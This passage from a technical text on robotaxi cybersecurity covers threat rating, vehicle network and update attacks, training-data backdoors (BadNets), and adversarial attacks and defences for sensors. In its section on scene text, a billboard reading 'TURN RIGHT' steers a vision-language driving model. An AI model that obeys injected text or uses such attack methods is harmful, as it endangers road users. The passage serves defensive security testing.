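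Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, use the standard's example of a car's headlamp system. Analysts first list the assets, or things worth protecting, such as the message that switches the headlamps on and off. They then ask what harm would result if someone read, altered or blocked it. A forged "off" message at night could cause the car to hit a tree, so they rate the impact as severe.

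Next they trace the attack paths. In this one, an attacker gets into the navigation computer over Bluetooth, and the gateway between the car's networks forwards the false message to the lamp switch. The standard's example rates the feasibility of this path as medium. A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
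| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged message scores 4, and the maker has to decide how to treat that risk. The maker can avoid it by leaving out Bluetooth, reduce it by having the gateway block lamp commands from the navigation computer, share it with a supplier or insurer, or accept it and record the reasons.

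The standard does not fix a method for rating feasibility, and the choice of method affects the result. When Marques and colleagues rated the same attack using a public catalogue of attack patterns, they got 3 instead of 4. One of the standard's example methods adds up points for what the attacker needs. Breier and Hou (2026) list the scales in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*: 0 to 19 for time, 0 to 8 for expertise, 0 to 11 for inside knowledge, 0 to 10 for difficulty of getting an opportunity, and 0 to 9 for equipment. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

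This example applies the method to a robotaxi, using invented ratings. All four attacks could kill someone, so the impact of each is severe. The points are in the order just given.

| Threat | Who might try it | Access needed | Points | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside object that makes the car misread a sign | Vandal, or someone hostile to robotaxis | A public road | 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4 | High | 5 |
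| Forged braking message on the internal network | Depot or workshop worker with a grudge | Hours alone with the car | 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21 | Low | 3 |
| Malicious update | Employee, perhaps working for criminals or a foreign state | The right to sign software | 4 + 3 + 11 + 1 + 0 = 19 | Medium | 4 |
| False remote instruction | Criminal who takes over a remote worker's account | The fleet operator's computers | 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 14 | Medium | 4 |

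Listing the roadside object here closes the gap between standards described earlier, and it turns out to be the highest risk of the four.

Treatment can change either rating. If two people must approve every software release, the dishonest employee's opportunity goes from easy to difficult, the total rises to 28, and the risk falls to 2. For the remote instruction, reducing the impact is probably easier. If the car's own collision check can reject a dangerous command, the worst result might be a blocked lane, a moderate impact, and the risk also falls to 2.

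The matrix does not account for how many cars an attack reaches. A forged message affects one car, while a malicious update could reach the whole fleet, yet after treatment the update has the lower score. Analysts should record the number of vehicles separately. Breier and Hou take a similar approach, requiring test results instead of a written argument when a serious hardware attack on one car would help with attacks on others.

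Ratings also go out of date. Once somebody publishes a way to forge the braking message, the next attacker needs a week instead of a month, less skill and no inside knowledge, so the total falls from 21 to 12 and the risk rises from 3 to 5. Breier and Hou recommend rating a known attack by what it takes to copy it, which seems right for cars that stay in service for well over a decade.

They also found that the standard's two other example methods rate the feasibility of every attack needing physical access as very low. One is based only on how remote the attacker can be. The other gives physical attacks a score of at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give the same rating to reading a key shared by the whole fleet through an open test port and to extracting a key from a hardened chip.

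### The internal network and the car's software

The computers in most cars exchange commands over a shared cable called a CAN bus, which has no built-in way to check who sent a message. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep Cherokee's mobile connection to cut its transmission on a motorway and, at low speed, to disable its brakes. They could do this because the entertainment system accepted commands from outside and the chip linking it to the CAN bus accepted altered software. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

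Message authentication detects messages from forged senders. The sending computer adds a code calculated from the message, a counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ, and the counter prevents anyone from replaying an old message. With a 24-bit code, each guess by a forger has 1 chance in 16.8 million of being right. At 100 guesses a second, the forger would have an even chance of success within about 32 hours, so the receiver should also raise an alarm after a few wrong codes.

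Message authentication doesn't stop an attacker who already controls one of the car's computers, because that computer still has its key and can send false messages with valid codes. It doesn't stop flooding either, because any computer on a CAN bus can keep the others from transmitting. Manufacturers therefore also put the entertainment system and the brakes on separate networks, joined by a gateway that forwards only listed messages. Each car also needs its own keys. Otherwise an attacker can buy a spare part, extract its key in a laboratory, and forge messages for the whole fleet.

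Secure start-up protects a car's software by having each stage check the digital signature on the next before running it. The car checks updates the same way. In 2016, researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely controlled a Tesla Model S, including its brakes. Tesla responded by requiring signed software for components on the internal network. The car must also reject older versions, or an attacker could reinstall a genuine release with a known flaw.

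An attacker may be able to bypass the signature check without breaking the cryptography. Breier and Hou explain that a brief electrical disturbance can make a processor skip an instruction, and that the equipment can cost as little as tens of dollars. If a single instruction decides whether the signature is valid, skipping it bypasses the check, so engineers repeat the check and make the software stop if the results disagree. Chips certified to level D, the strictest in ISO 26262, have proved vulnerable, probably because their protections are designed for random faults.

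Seven of the ten published attacks that Breier and Hou reviewed used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four targeted a cryptographic calculation. A maker should therefore close its development ports before paying for laboratory tests of its encryption.

Even a perfect signature check shows only where an update came from. Waymo's faulty school-bus update was genuine, so manufacturers need to release updates in stages as well as sign them.

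### Maps, remote links and shared data

A map that omits a stop sign can make a car less careful. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on an empty street. This affected navigation data, not the detailed map a robotaxi uses, but it worked because Google Maps accepted data from many devices without checking that they were independent. Map security also protects other safety measures. Waymo used map changes to keep its cars off roads likely to flood, and anyone who could edit the map could undo those changes.

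Manufacturers can sign map data and give each version an expiry date. They can also let a single source add a restriction but require a second source, such as the car's own cameras, to confirm before one is removed. A false stop sign would then cause a needless stop, while deleting a real one would have no effect until a second source confirmed the deletion.

Remote assistance gives people outside the car influence over it. The British paper *Remote driving* (Law Commission, 2026) includes cybersecurity and terrorism among the safety challenges. In 2022 attackers flooded Yandex's taxi service with false orders that sent dozens of human drivers to the same part of Moscow and caused a traffic jam. Robotaxis would probably have gone there too, because each order looked valid.

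GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises a British warning that a hacked fleet operator could send unauthorised requests to vehicles. The new UN rules for automated driving let operators switch the ADS off remotely. A false switch-off command to a thousand cars at rush hour could leave them all stopped in traffic, even if each one reached a mitigated risk condition correctly.

Operators can require a separate login for each worker and limit what each role may do. Instructions should expire within a second or so, because an attacker may replay "the junction is clear" when it is no longer true. Requiring a second person's approval to stop more than a set number of cars from one workstation would limit the damage from a stolen account.

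Some research vehicles also share sensor data by radio, which helps a car respond to a pedestrian hidden from its own sensors. A dishonest participant could invent or omit objects. A signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that the data is true, so receivers compare reports and trust a car less if it disagrees with the majority.

In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Arizona turned this defence against an honest car by designing objects that its lidar misses but other cars detect. The honest car then disagrees with the rest, and the defence discounts its data. This happened in up to 88% of test scenarios and lowered detection precision by up to 6 points. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detection model and the defence, so these are worst-case figures. Ignoring areas where a car's own checks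 were doubtful cut the attack's success by 35% to 100%. A simpler safeguard is never to let shared data delete an object the car itself has detected.

### Training data

In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) include poisoned training data among eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this kind of attack in *BadNets* (2017) by training a street-sign classifier that handled ordinary stop signs normally but labelled them as speed limits when they carried a particular sticker. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal such a flaw because the test images don't contain the sticker.

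Spot checks of the data can also miss tampering. If a labelling contractor alters 200 images in a million, a random check of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires checking about 15,000 images, and the checkers must also notice that the label is wrong.

The main protection is provenance, a record of which car made each recording, who labelled it and who changed it later. The maker can detect any later change to a file by storing a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file. If it discovers a dishonest contractor, it can remove that firm's work and retrain the model. It should also get its test data from a different supplier, so that one firm can't corrupt both the training data and the test data.

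### Owners as attackers

An owner who tampers with a car has unlimited time with it and can buy spare parts to practise on. Disabling a safety monitor also endangers people outside the car, who never agreed to the risk. Breier and Hou point out that analysts easily overlook owners because the standard rates harm to road users, and owners seem to harm only themselves.

In 2018 NHTSA told the seller of the "Autopilot Buddy" to stop selling it. The device pressed on a Tesla's steering wheel to imitate a driver's hand, and the car's software treated that force as a sign that the driver was paying attention. Tesla later began monitoring drivers with a cabin camera and suspended Autopilot for those who repeatedly ignored warnings. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

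Combining steering force, eye direction and responses to prompts makes driver monitoring harder to cheat, but stricter checks annoy attentive drivers. If a camera checks once a second and wrongly flags an attentive driver 1 time in 10,000, the driver gets a false warning about every 2.8 hours. At 1 in 1,000, the warnings come about every 17 minutes, which gives more owners a reason to defeat the check. Defeated checks also make the safety record unreliable, because the maker counts those miles as supervised.

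Owners may also tamper with their cars to get features they haven't paid for. In 2023 researchers from the Technical University of Berlin ran their own software on a Tesla's entertainment computer, which let them unlock paid features such as heated seats. The flaw was in the processor's start-up protection, so Tesla couldn't remove it with an update. Unlocking heated seats endangers nobody, but an unlocked driver-assistance feature might run on a car or in a country for which the maker never validated it. Makers can check on their own servers whether a car is entitled to a feature, and keep the driving computer separate from the entertainment computer.

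### What Regulations 155 and 156 require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its security management, valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, including every threat on a long list, protect against them and test the protections. It must also report to the authority at least once a year.

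*UN Regulation No. 156* requires vehicle makers to protect software updates from manipulation, confirm that they suit the target vehicles, and keep a register of software versions. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that both regulations are based on audits, in which auditors examine management systems and interview staff. Audits suit security because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, but a maker can follow a sound process and still build an insecure car. For updates, auditors check that the maker has a suitable process for testing software, not whether a car running the latest release stops for school buses.

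Under Regulation 155, the authority also tests a sample of a vehicle's protections, concentrating on risks that the maker's own assessment rated high. If the maker's method gives every physical attack a very low rating, it could unintentionally steer testers away from an open debugging port. An auditor should therefore check some low ratings, starting with those that assume an attacker lacks time or access.

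The regulation also leaves out fleet operators. It requires makers to manage risks from suppliers, but operators are customers, so the British paper proposed adding them. An earlier British proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025), also identified software development as a gap.

Responsibility can be split between authorities too. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records a case, reported by Germany, in which one authority certified the maker and another approved the vehicle, causing problems with assessment and enforcement. Germany also asked who is responsible for vehicles still on the road after their maker closes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Neither regulation applies in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

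### Protecting crash recordings

Investigators need to know whether the ADS was driving, what it detected and what it commanded. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules adopted in June 2026 require a data storage system that records safety-related events. Regulation 155 lists falsified driving data and deleted event logs among the threats a manufacturer must consider.

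A vehicle's maker usually controls both the recorded data and the software that reads it, and the maker may be a defendant in a lawsuit over a crash. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it didn't have key data from the car. An expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it. The court got the evidence only because someone outside the company could examine the hardware.

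A chain of fingerprints reveals whether records have been altered. The car calculates each record's fingerprint from the record's contents and the previous fingerprint. If someone edits record 4 of 10, the fingerprints from 4 onwards no longer match. A person who controls the software could recalculate all of them, so the car should regularly send the latest one to an independent body. Sending one 32-byte fingerprint a second uses less than 3 megabytes a day per car. The independent body can later confirm that the video is unchanged, and passengers' privacy is protected because the car sends it only fingerprints.

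Fingerprints can't restore a deleted recording or correct a false one. If the recorder stores only the object list, the evidence will omit any pedestrian the perception system missed, so the car should also keep raw camera and lidar data from the seconds around a crash. Even an unaltered record can mislead, as the report on the Tesla that hit a construction barricade showed, so the record should also identify who gave each command.

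## Testing against manipulated sensor input

The roadside object scored highest in the threat table, but that score was based on the assumption that the object would fool the car. Testers have to find out whether it does and how often. Results for the detector alone can be very different from results for the whole car.

### What manipulation does to each input

| Input | What changes | Error to look for | What the car might do |
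|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The look of a sign, a road user or the road surface | Sign missed, misread or invented; lane line in the wrong place | Run a stop sign or leave its lane |
| Lidar, points added | A cluster of points shaped like a vehicle appears | Phantom object | Brake hard with traffic behind |
| Lidar, points removed | Part of the scan goes blank | Real object missing | Hit the object |
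| Radar | False echoes | Phantom, missing object or wrong speed | Brake for nothing or follow too closely |
| Positioning | False satellite signals, or a scan that no longer fits the map | Car placed in the wrong lane | Steer off the road |
| Text in the scene | Words on a billboard or sign | Words taken as an instruction | Turn or drive on when it shouldn't |

Cameras can be manipulated in more ways than other sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe printed patterns, shadows, projected light and pictures of pedestrians on electronic displays. In one experiment, reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. One kind of patch looks harmless by day and misleads the classifier only when headlights shine on it, so daytime tests alone would miss it.

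*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary mirrors can fool lidar without any electronics. A mirror can redirect the car's laser pulses to another object and back, so the lidar reports that object as if it stood behind the mirror. If the pulses never return, whatever the mirror covers disappears from the scan. On a real car running the complete Autoware software, the false points led to unnecessary emergency braking. Shop windows and wet roads reflect laser light in the same way, so mirror tests are also useful for validating perception under normal conditions.

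Some attacks do not change the list of detected objects. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports attacks on the software that matches lidar scans to a map. On real ground vehicles, they shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a lane, with all three matching methods tested. Other attacks slow perception down. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes one that floods the camera software with false bounding boxes and caused crashes in 95% of attempts. Testers should therefore record position error and processing time as well as detections.

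### ATLAS: better detectors and phantom cars

Most published lidar attacks were tested on detectors that are now several years old. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent ones. They made 12 manipulated versions of each of 195 recorded drives from Waymo's public data, each about 20 seconds long, for a total of more than 460,000 lidar scans. Six versions add a phantom vehicle 15 to 20 metres ahead, with varying numbers of points, that either stays fixed on the road or moves with the car. The other six remove points around a real vehicle. Manipulated and clean stretches alternate every 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 48 metres.

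The table gives results for the version with the densest phantom fixed on the road and the version that removes points over the widest area. Clean accuracy is mAP on the original recordings, multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Scans combined | Clean accuracy | Phantom accepted | Real vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (lidar and camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
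| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors which do better on clean data resist removal better but accept phantoms more readily. The pattern holds, but the number of scans a detector combines seems to explain it better than accuracy does. DSVT is nearly as accurate as the best detectors but behaves like the weak ones, and CenterPoint-4f behaves like the strong ones despite its modest accuracy. Even the more resistant detectors did poorly in one of the other removal versions, where every detector lost the target at least 94% of the time.

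The researchers trace the weakness to a common training practice. To give a detector more examples, engineers copy the lidar points of a car from one recording and paste them into another, often without checking whether something would have blocked the view. A pasted car looks much like an injected one, so the detector may learn to accept both. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't train the same detector with and without pasted objects. Instead, they added a memory module to PHiM, which helped against removal but raised the share of phantoms accepted in five of six settings, by up to 6 points. They argue that accumulating errors can't explain the increase, because the module works within a single scan, and that the training data is therefore the likely cause. A maker could run the direct test fairly cheaply.

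MSF-8f accepted more than half of the phantoms, yet its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because one false car among thousands of real objects hardly changes the average. A maker that tracked only mAP would miss the attack. Attack duration also matters for testing, because an attack gets stronger as it continues. In one version of the removal attack, CenterPoint-4f lost the target about 47% of the time on the first manipulated scan and about 90% once all four of its scans were manipulated. A single clean scan brought the figure back to about 15%.

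ATLAS counts a vehicle as detected only if the predicted box overlaps it by at least 70%. If the box is badly placed, a real car counts as hidden and a phantom counts as rejected, though the planner might still brake for either. ATLAS therefore probably overstates the danger from removal and understates the danger from phantoms. It also simulates the manipulation from published measurements, and nobody has yet checked its ranking of detectors against real equipment.

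### Attacks on fusion

Combining data from several sensors, known as sensor fusion, should make a car harder to fool, but few researchers have tested this. In their April 2026 review of 48 studies, Khan and colleagues found only seven that attacked fusion, and at least three of those manipulated a single sensor. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Many papers demonstrate a weakness in one sensor and then recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it.

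ATLAS gives reason to doubt that adding cameras to lidar is enough to reject phantom objects. LoGoNet combines the two, and its camera images were clean, showing an empty road where the phantom was. It still accepted 37% of phantoms, more than the lidar-only CenterPoint. LoGoNet uses images to enrich the lidar data but doesn't check whether the two agree.

Attackers might also manipulate the camera and lidar together so that both show the same false object. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this by inserting matching images and lidar points into 400 recorded scenes. The detector accepted 176 of 200 phantom cars and 166 of 200 phantom pedestrians, or 85.5% overall. This is weaker evidence against fusion than it appears. They inserted the images and points directly into the data, so the test doesn't show that anyone could produce them on a road. The detector, PointPillars,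 dates from 2019 and was designed for lidar alone. They didn't test the lidar phantom without the image, and it might have fooled the detector almost as often.

A fusion test needs four versions of each scene: clean, camera manipulated, lidar manipulated, and both manipulated. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car accepts phantom objects in 2%, 5%, 80% and 85% of scenes respectively. Manipulating lidar alone then works almost as often as manipulating both sensors, so the fusion rule is hardly checking lidar detections against the camera. If the lidar-only figure were 10% instead, the rule would be rejecting most phantoms that appear in only one sensor's data, and an attacker would usually need to fool both sensors.

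Khan and colleagues found no study of slow manipulation either. In the earlier fusion example, a calibration error of about 0.6 degrees between camera and lidar was enough to stop their boxes from matching. Malicious software that shifted the calibration by 0.05 degrees a week would reach that error in about three months, and no single day's test would show a sudden change.

### Does a fooled detector mean a crash?

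*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers to trace how errors pass from the sensors to the car's movements. Tracking, prediction and planning can filter out an error, but they can also enlarge it. Tracking fills the gaps when a phantom object appears in only some scans. Prediction can forecast a collision with a phantom that is still some distance away, so a moving phantom may cause hard braking even if it never comes close. Tests should therefore include moving phantoms as well as stationary ones.

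In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues printed altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them on a real road, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then removed the sign from a simulated car's object list at the same rates. The detectors missed the signs in up to 71% of frames, but the simulated car never ran the sign in ten approaches at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

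The averages included distances that didn't determine whether the car could stop in time. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to stop. One altered sign went undetected in 53% of frames overall, but the detector found it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, early enough for the tracker to confirm the sign before the car had to brake. The 71% miss rate is even weaker evidence that the alteration worked, since that detector also missed an unaltered sign in 66% of frames over the same distances, mostly because it couldn't make out any sign beyond 20 metres.

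When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the patterns for the distances that matter to braking, the car drove through the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. One new pattern hid the sign in only 62% of frames overall but made the car run it in all ten approaches at 35 mph. With gentler braking, one of the original signs caused violations in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. Patterned T-shirts from earlier research, meant to hide a pedestrian, led to a collision in about 47% of runs without any redesign. The simulation dropped frames at random, which favours the car because real misses often persist.

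The same laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, then tested four car models on sale from leading brands. The study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), was presented at a security conference in 2025. The cars show the driver the signs they recognise, and an attack succeeded if the right sign didn't appear when it should. The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and altered pattern, with three runs each. Attacks succeeded in two combinations (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the patterns.

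Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car model, and each worked in all three runs. An attacker could buy that model, try the six patterns and keep one that works, so the 6.7% average matters little to its maker. Three runs are also too few to show that the other cars resist these attacks, since zero successes in three runs rules out only success rates above 63%, with 95% confidence. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave each car about 22 seconds to recognise a sign over the last 50 metres. At 35 mph, it would have had about three seconds.

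The researchers think one reason for the low success rate is that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The car still acted as if the sign were there. Waymo's car seems to have lacked this kind of memory when traffic hid the police officer.

When a car remembers the signs it has detected, it is harder to hide a real sign from it and easier to make it register a false one. Suppose a car gets ten separate chances to recognise a sign, and a pattern has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time. The pattern must succeed all ten times, which happens in 35% of approaches. A false sign with only a 10% chance of fooling the detector each time needs to succeed just once, which happens in 65% of approaches. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks this way, some with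 reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

Component scores can therefore be too high or too low. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites both the stop-sign result and a study in which patterns on the road surface steered cars out of their lane before a driver could have reacted. It argues for closed-loop testing on real hardware, which Yahia and colleagues did with their mirrors.

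### End-to-end planners and text in the scene

To test an end-to-end planner, the tester has to measure the driving itself. *Off the Rails* (2026) added patches to recorded scenes from NAVSIM, the benchmark in which other road users repeat their recorded movements. For one planner, the share of scenes with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

The paper also reports results for a patch with a random texture, which is a useful control. On one drive, the random patch had a 100% attack success rate against one planner but didn't change that planner's collision rate, so the success rate evidently measured something other than danger.

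Closed-loop results can also be confusing. *ReasonBreak* (2026) manipulated the input to two Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning before they drive, and some kinds of incident became rarer under attack. The paper explains that when a car's path is already unstable, a disturbance can prevent one failure while causing another. Alpamayo-1.5 often left the road even without manipulation, so a count of its road departures under attack doesn't show how much the attack contributed. Testers need to run the same scenes without manipulation and count collisions, road departures and wrong-lane driving separately.

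Models that can read text create a further problem, because anyone can place misleading text beside a road. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gave a vision-language model six camera views and the command "Drive ahead", but the model turned right when a billboard in the scene read "TURN RIGHT". In another scene, the model was told to drive forward and ignored a real "Road Closed" sign. These are single demonstrations with a model choosing from a short list of actions, so they don't establish a failure rate for a car on the road.

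A model that ignored all text would never obey misleading words, but it would also miss instructions it must follow. A tester should therefore use pairs of scenes with words of similar size and position, one from a source the car must obey and one from a source it must not. If a model tested on 50 pairs ignores the text in all the misleading scenes but also in 40 of the genuine ones, it hasn't learned which text it must obey.

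### Running the test

A test starts with a written description of the threat, including who could carry out the attack, what they would need, and how the car should behave despite it. For a sticker on a stop sign, the attacker might be a vandal with no knowledge of the car's software, and the car might be required to stop before the line when approaching at any speed up to 35 mph.

The tester then measures the component and the vehicle in the same runs. The useful component result is whether the sign was in the object list while the car could still stop, and the vehicle result is whether the car crossed the line. Here is an invented example, with 30 approaches to each sign on a closed track:

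| Sign | Sign not reported in time | Car crossed the line |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary sticker of the same size | 2 | 1 |
| Manipulated sticker | 12 | 6 |

The gap between 12 and 6 needs an explanation. A map that lists the stop sign may have prevented failure in the other six runs. If so, the result won't hold where the map is out of date. The middle row shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the sign with anything at all. If the special pattern were no worse than an ordinary sticker, a split at least as lopsided as 6 to 1 would still occur about 5% of the time. The estimate is also rough, since 6 failures in 30 runs fits any true rate from about 8% to 39%. More runs would reduce both uncertainties. Wang, Luo and colleagues used ten runs for each speed, but ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

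For phantom objects, the same test needs a following vehicle, or at least a calculation of whether one could have stopped in time, because hard braking on an empty track looks harmless.

Testers should search for the worst pattern and measure its effect in separate steps. Suppose a tester tries 30 patterns three times each, and every pattern has a true success rate of 20%. There is about a 21% chance that at least one will succeed all three times and appear to work every time. The tester should pick the most promising patterns, then run them again and count only the new runs.

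Several common errors make results look better or worse than they are:

- Scoring single frames hides the effects of tracking and memory, and can miss attacks that get stronger over several scans.
- Testing an old detector can give the wrong answer about a new one, as the phantoms in ATLAS show.
- Averaging over all distances mixes frames that decide whether the car stops with frames that don't matter.
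- Testing only in sunshine misses patterns that work at night.

Wang, Xie and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturer of the vulnerable car and didn't name the model publicly. Other testers should do the same, because attackers can often exploit a weakness using the same details a manufacturer needs to fix it.

A failed attack should lower the feasibility rating in the threat analysis only a little. The stop signs that fooled no simulated car in 2023 succeeded most of the time after the same researchers redesigned them once. The carmaker should therefore repeat the tests when someone publishes a better attack, even if the car has not changed.

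## Detecting manipulation and responding safely

Retesting finds only weaknesses that somebody has thought to try, so a car also needs defences that work while it drives. Such a defence has to judge whether sensor data may be false, and the car then has to do something sensible about it. The available methods rely on different evidence, and each has its own gap:

| Defence | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
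|---|---|---|---|
| Physical checks on each scan | Phantoms that let laser beams through or cast no shadow | Phantoms that obey the rule, or are far away | Computing time; may discard real objects |
| Consistency over time | Objects that appear from nowhere or jump | A phantom that moves like a real vehicle | Several scans of delay |
| Agreement between sensors | False data in one sensor | Matching false data in two | A second sensor; false alarms in the dark |
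| Randomised or coded laser pulses | Most injected points | Jamming and mirrors | New sensor hardware |
| Hardened training | Manipulation like the training examples | Anything unlike them | Labelled examples, retraining and revalidation |
| Proofs of robustness | Every manipulation within a stated limit | Everything outside the limit | Heavy computing, often lower accuracy |

### Shadows, motion and second opinions

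A real car stops laser beams, so it leaves an empty patch, or shadow, behind it in the scan. Early attacks could inject only 100 or 200 points, far fewer than a nearby car returns, and many beams passed through the phantom to the road beyond. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced two defenses based on this difference. CARLO rejects objects that break the rules of occlusion, and SVF is a detector that learns the same rules. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) examined the shadows and identified abnormal ones with more than 94% accuracy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

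That accuracy is too low to rely on the check alone. With 40 objects in view, an error rate of 6% would mean about two wrong results in every scan. The check also takes 3 to 21 milliseconds per object, so testing all 40 would take longer than the tenth of a second between scans. It makes more sense to test only objects that would cause the car to brake.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reproduced these defences. CARLO and SVF worked against simple phantoms only when the phantoms were close in front of the car, and the shadow check did worse than reported because real shadows are noisy. More seriously, an attacker could exploit CARLO to make the car miss a real object.

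Checks over time rely on real objects moving smoothly. At 10 scans per second, an object that shifts 6 metres between two scans would be travelling at 216 km/h. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced motion as a test of whether a lidar object is real. A phantom that appears far off and approaches at a believable speed would probably pass this test. Waiting for four scans also delays the response, and a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels 6 metres in that time.

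Comparing lidar with a camera can help detect manipulation, but Yahia and colleagues point out that the two also disagree for innocent reasons, such as low light or an obstructed view. If a car ignores every lidar object the camera can't confirm, it will ignore some real pedestrians at night, but if it accepts those objects, an attacker can fool it in the dark by manipulating lidar alone. The comparison also fails if an attacker manipulates both sensors consistently, as in the simulated attack on fusion described earlier.

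### Changing what the lidar sends

Because lidar measures distance by timing its pulses, an attacker who wants a phantom object to appear at a chosen place has to fire a laser at the right moment. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. If the lidar shifts each pulse by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, injected points scatter over 15 metres and no longer form the shape of a car. Some sensors also give their pulses a code, or fingerprint, and reject echoes without it.

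Neither measure stops an attacker who only wants to hide something. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that a rapid stream of laser pulses can mask the real echoes and leave almost pure noise. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the whole light signal the sensor received, before the sensor reduces it to points, but standard lidars don't output that signal. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) reports that adapted versions of the attack still work against lidars with timing fingerprints. Its proposed chip varies the strength of the pulses as well as their timing, but protects only cars fitted with it.

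Mirrors get round all of this because they send back the lidar's own light.

### MirrorGuard

In the mirror attack described earlier, a board 6 metres from the lidar might reflect a parked car 5 metres from the board, and the lidar would then record an object 11 metres away. The returning pulse has the right timing and code, so it passes every pulse check. The board can also reflect the approaching car, causing it to brake for its own reflection.

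Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, designed software that looks for large flat surfaces in each scan and applies three physical tests to whatever appears behind them:

- The line from the lidar to a false point must pass through the mirror's outline.
- A mirror is opaque, so a point recorded behind it can't have come from a direct beam.
- The light loses strength at the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 40% of the light each time returns only 16%. In the real recordings, phantoms were 14% to 17% as bright as other surfaces at a similar distance.

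The software normally needs at least four observations to confirm a phantom. It then deletes the false points before any detector receives them. Deleting them matters because Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the vehicle's path, even one the detector can't label.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings of the original mirror attack, made at about 8 km/h. It removed 96.31% of the phantom's points. Of all the points it removed, 98.30% were false, and it deleted 483 of 22.9 million genuine points. The remaining false points can affect planning if they still form an obstacle. With the largest board, a phantom blocked the car's path in 41 of 85 scans without MirrorGuard and in 1 with it.

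The software took an average of 59 milliseconds per scan on a server processor. It finished 98.9% of scans within the 100 milliseconds before the next one arrived, so it would overrun about once every nine seconds.

The researchers then let Autoware drive in simulation:

| Simulated test | Without MirrorGuard | With MirrorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Car stopped for the phantom, mirror at 45° | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
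| Car stopped for the phantom, mirror at 60° | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
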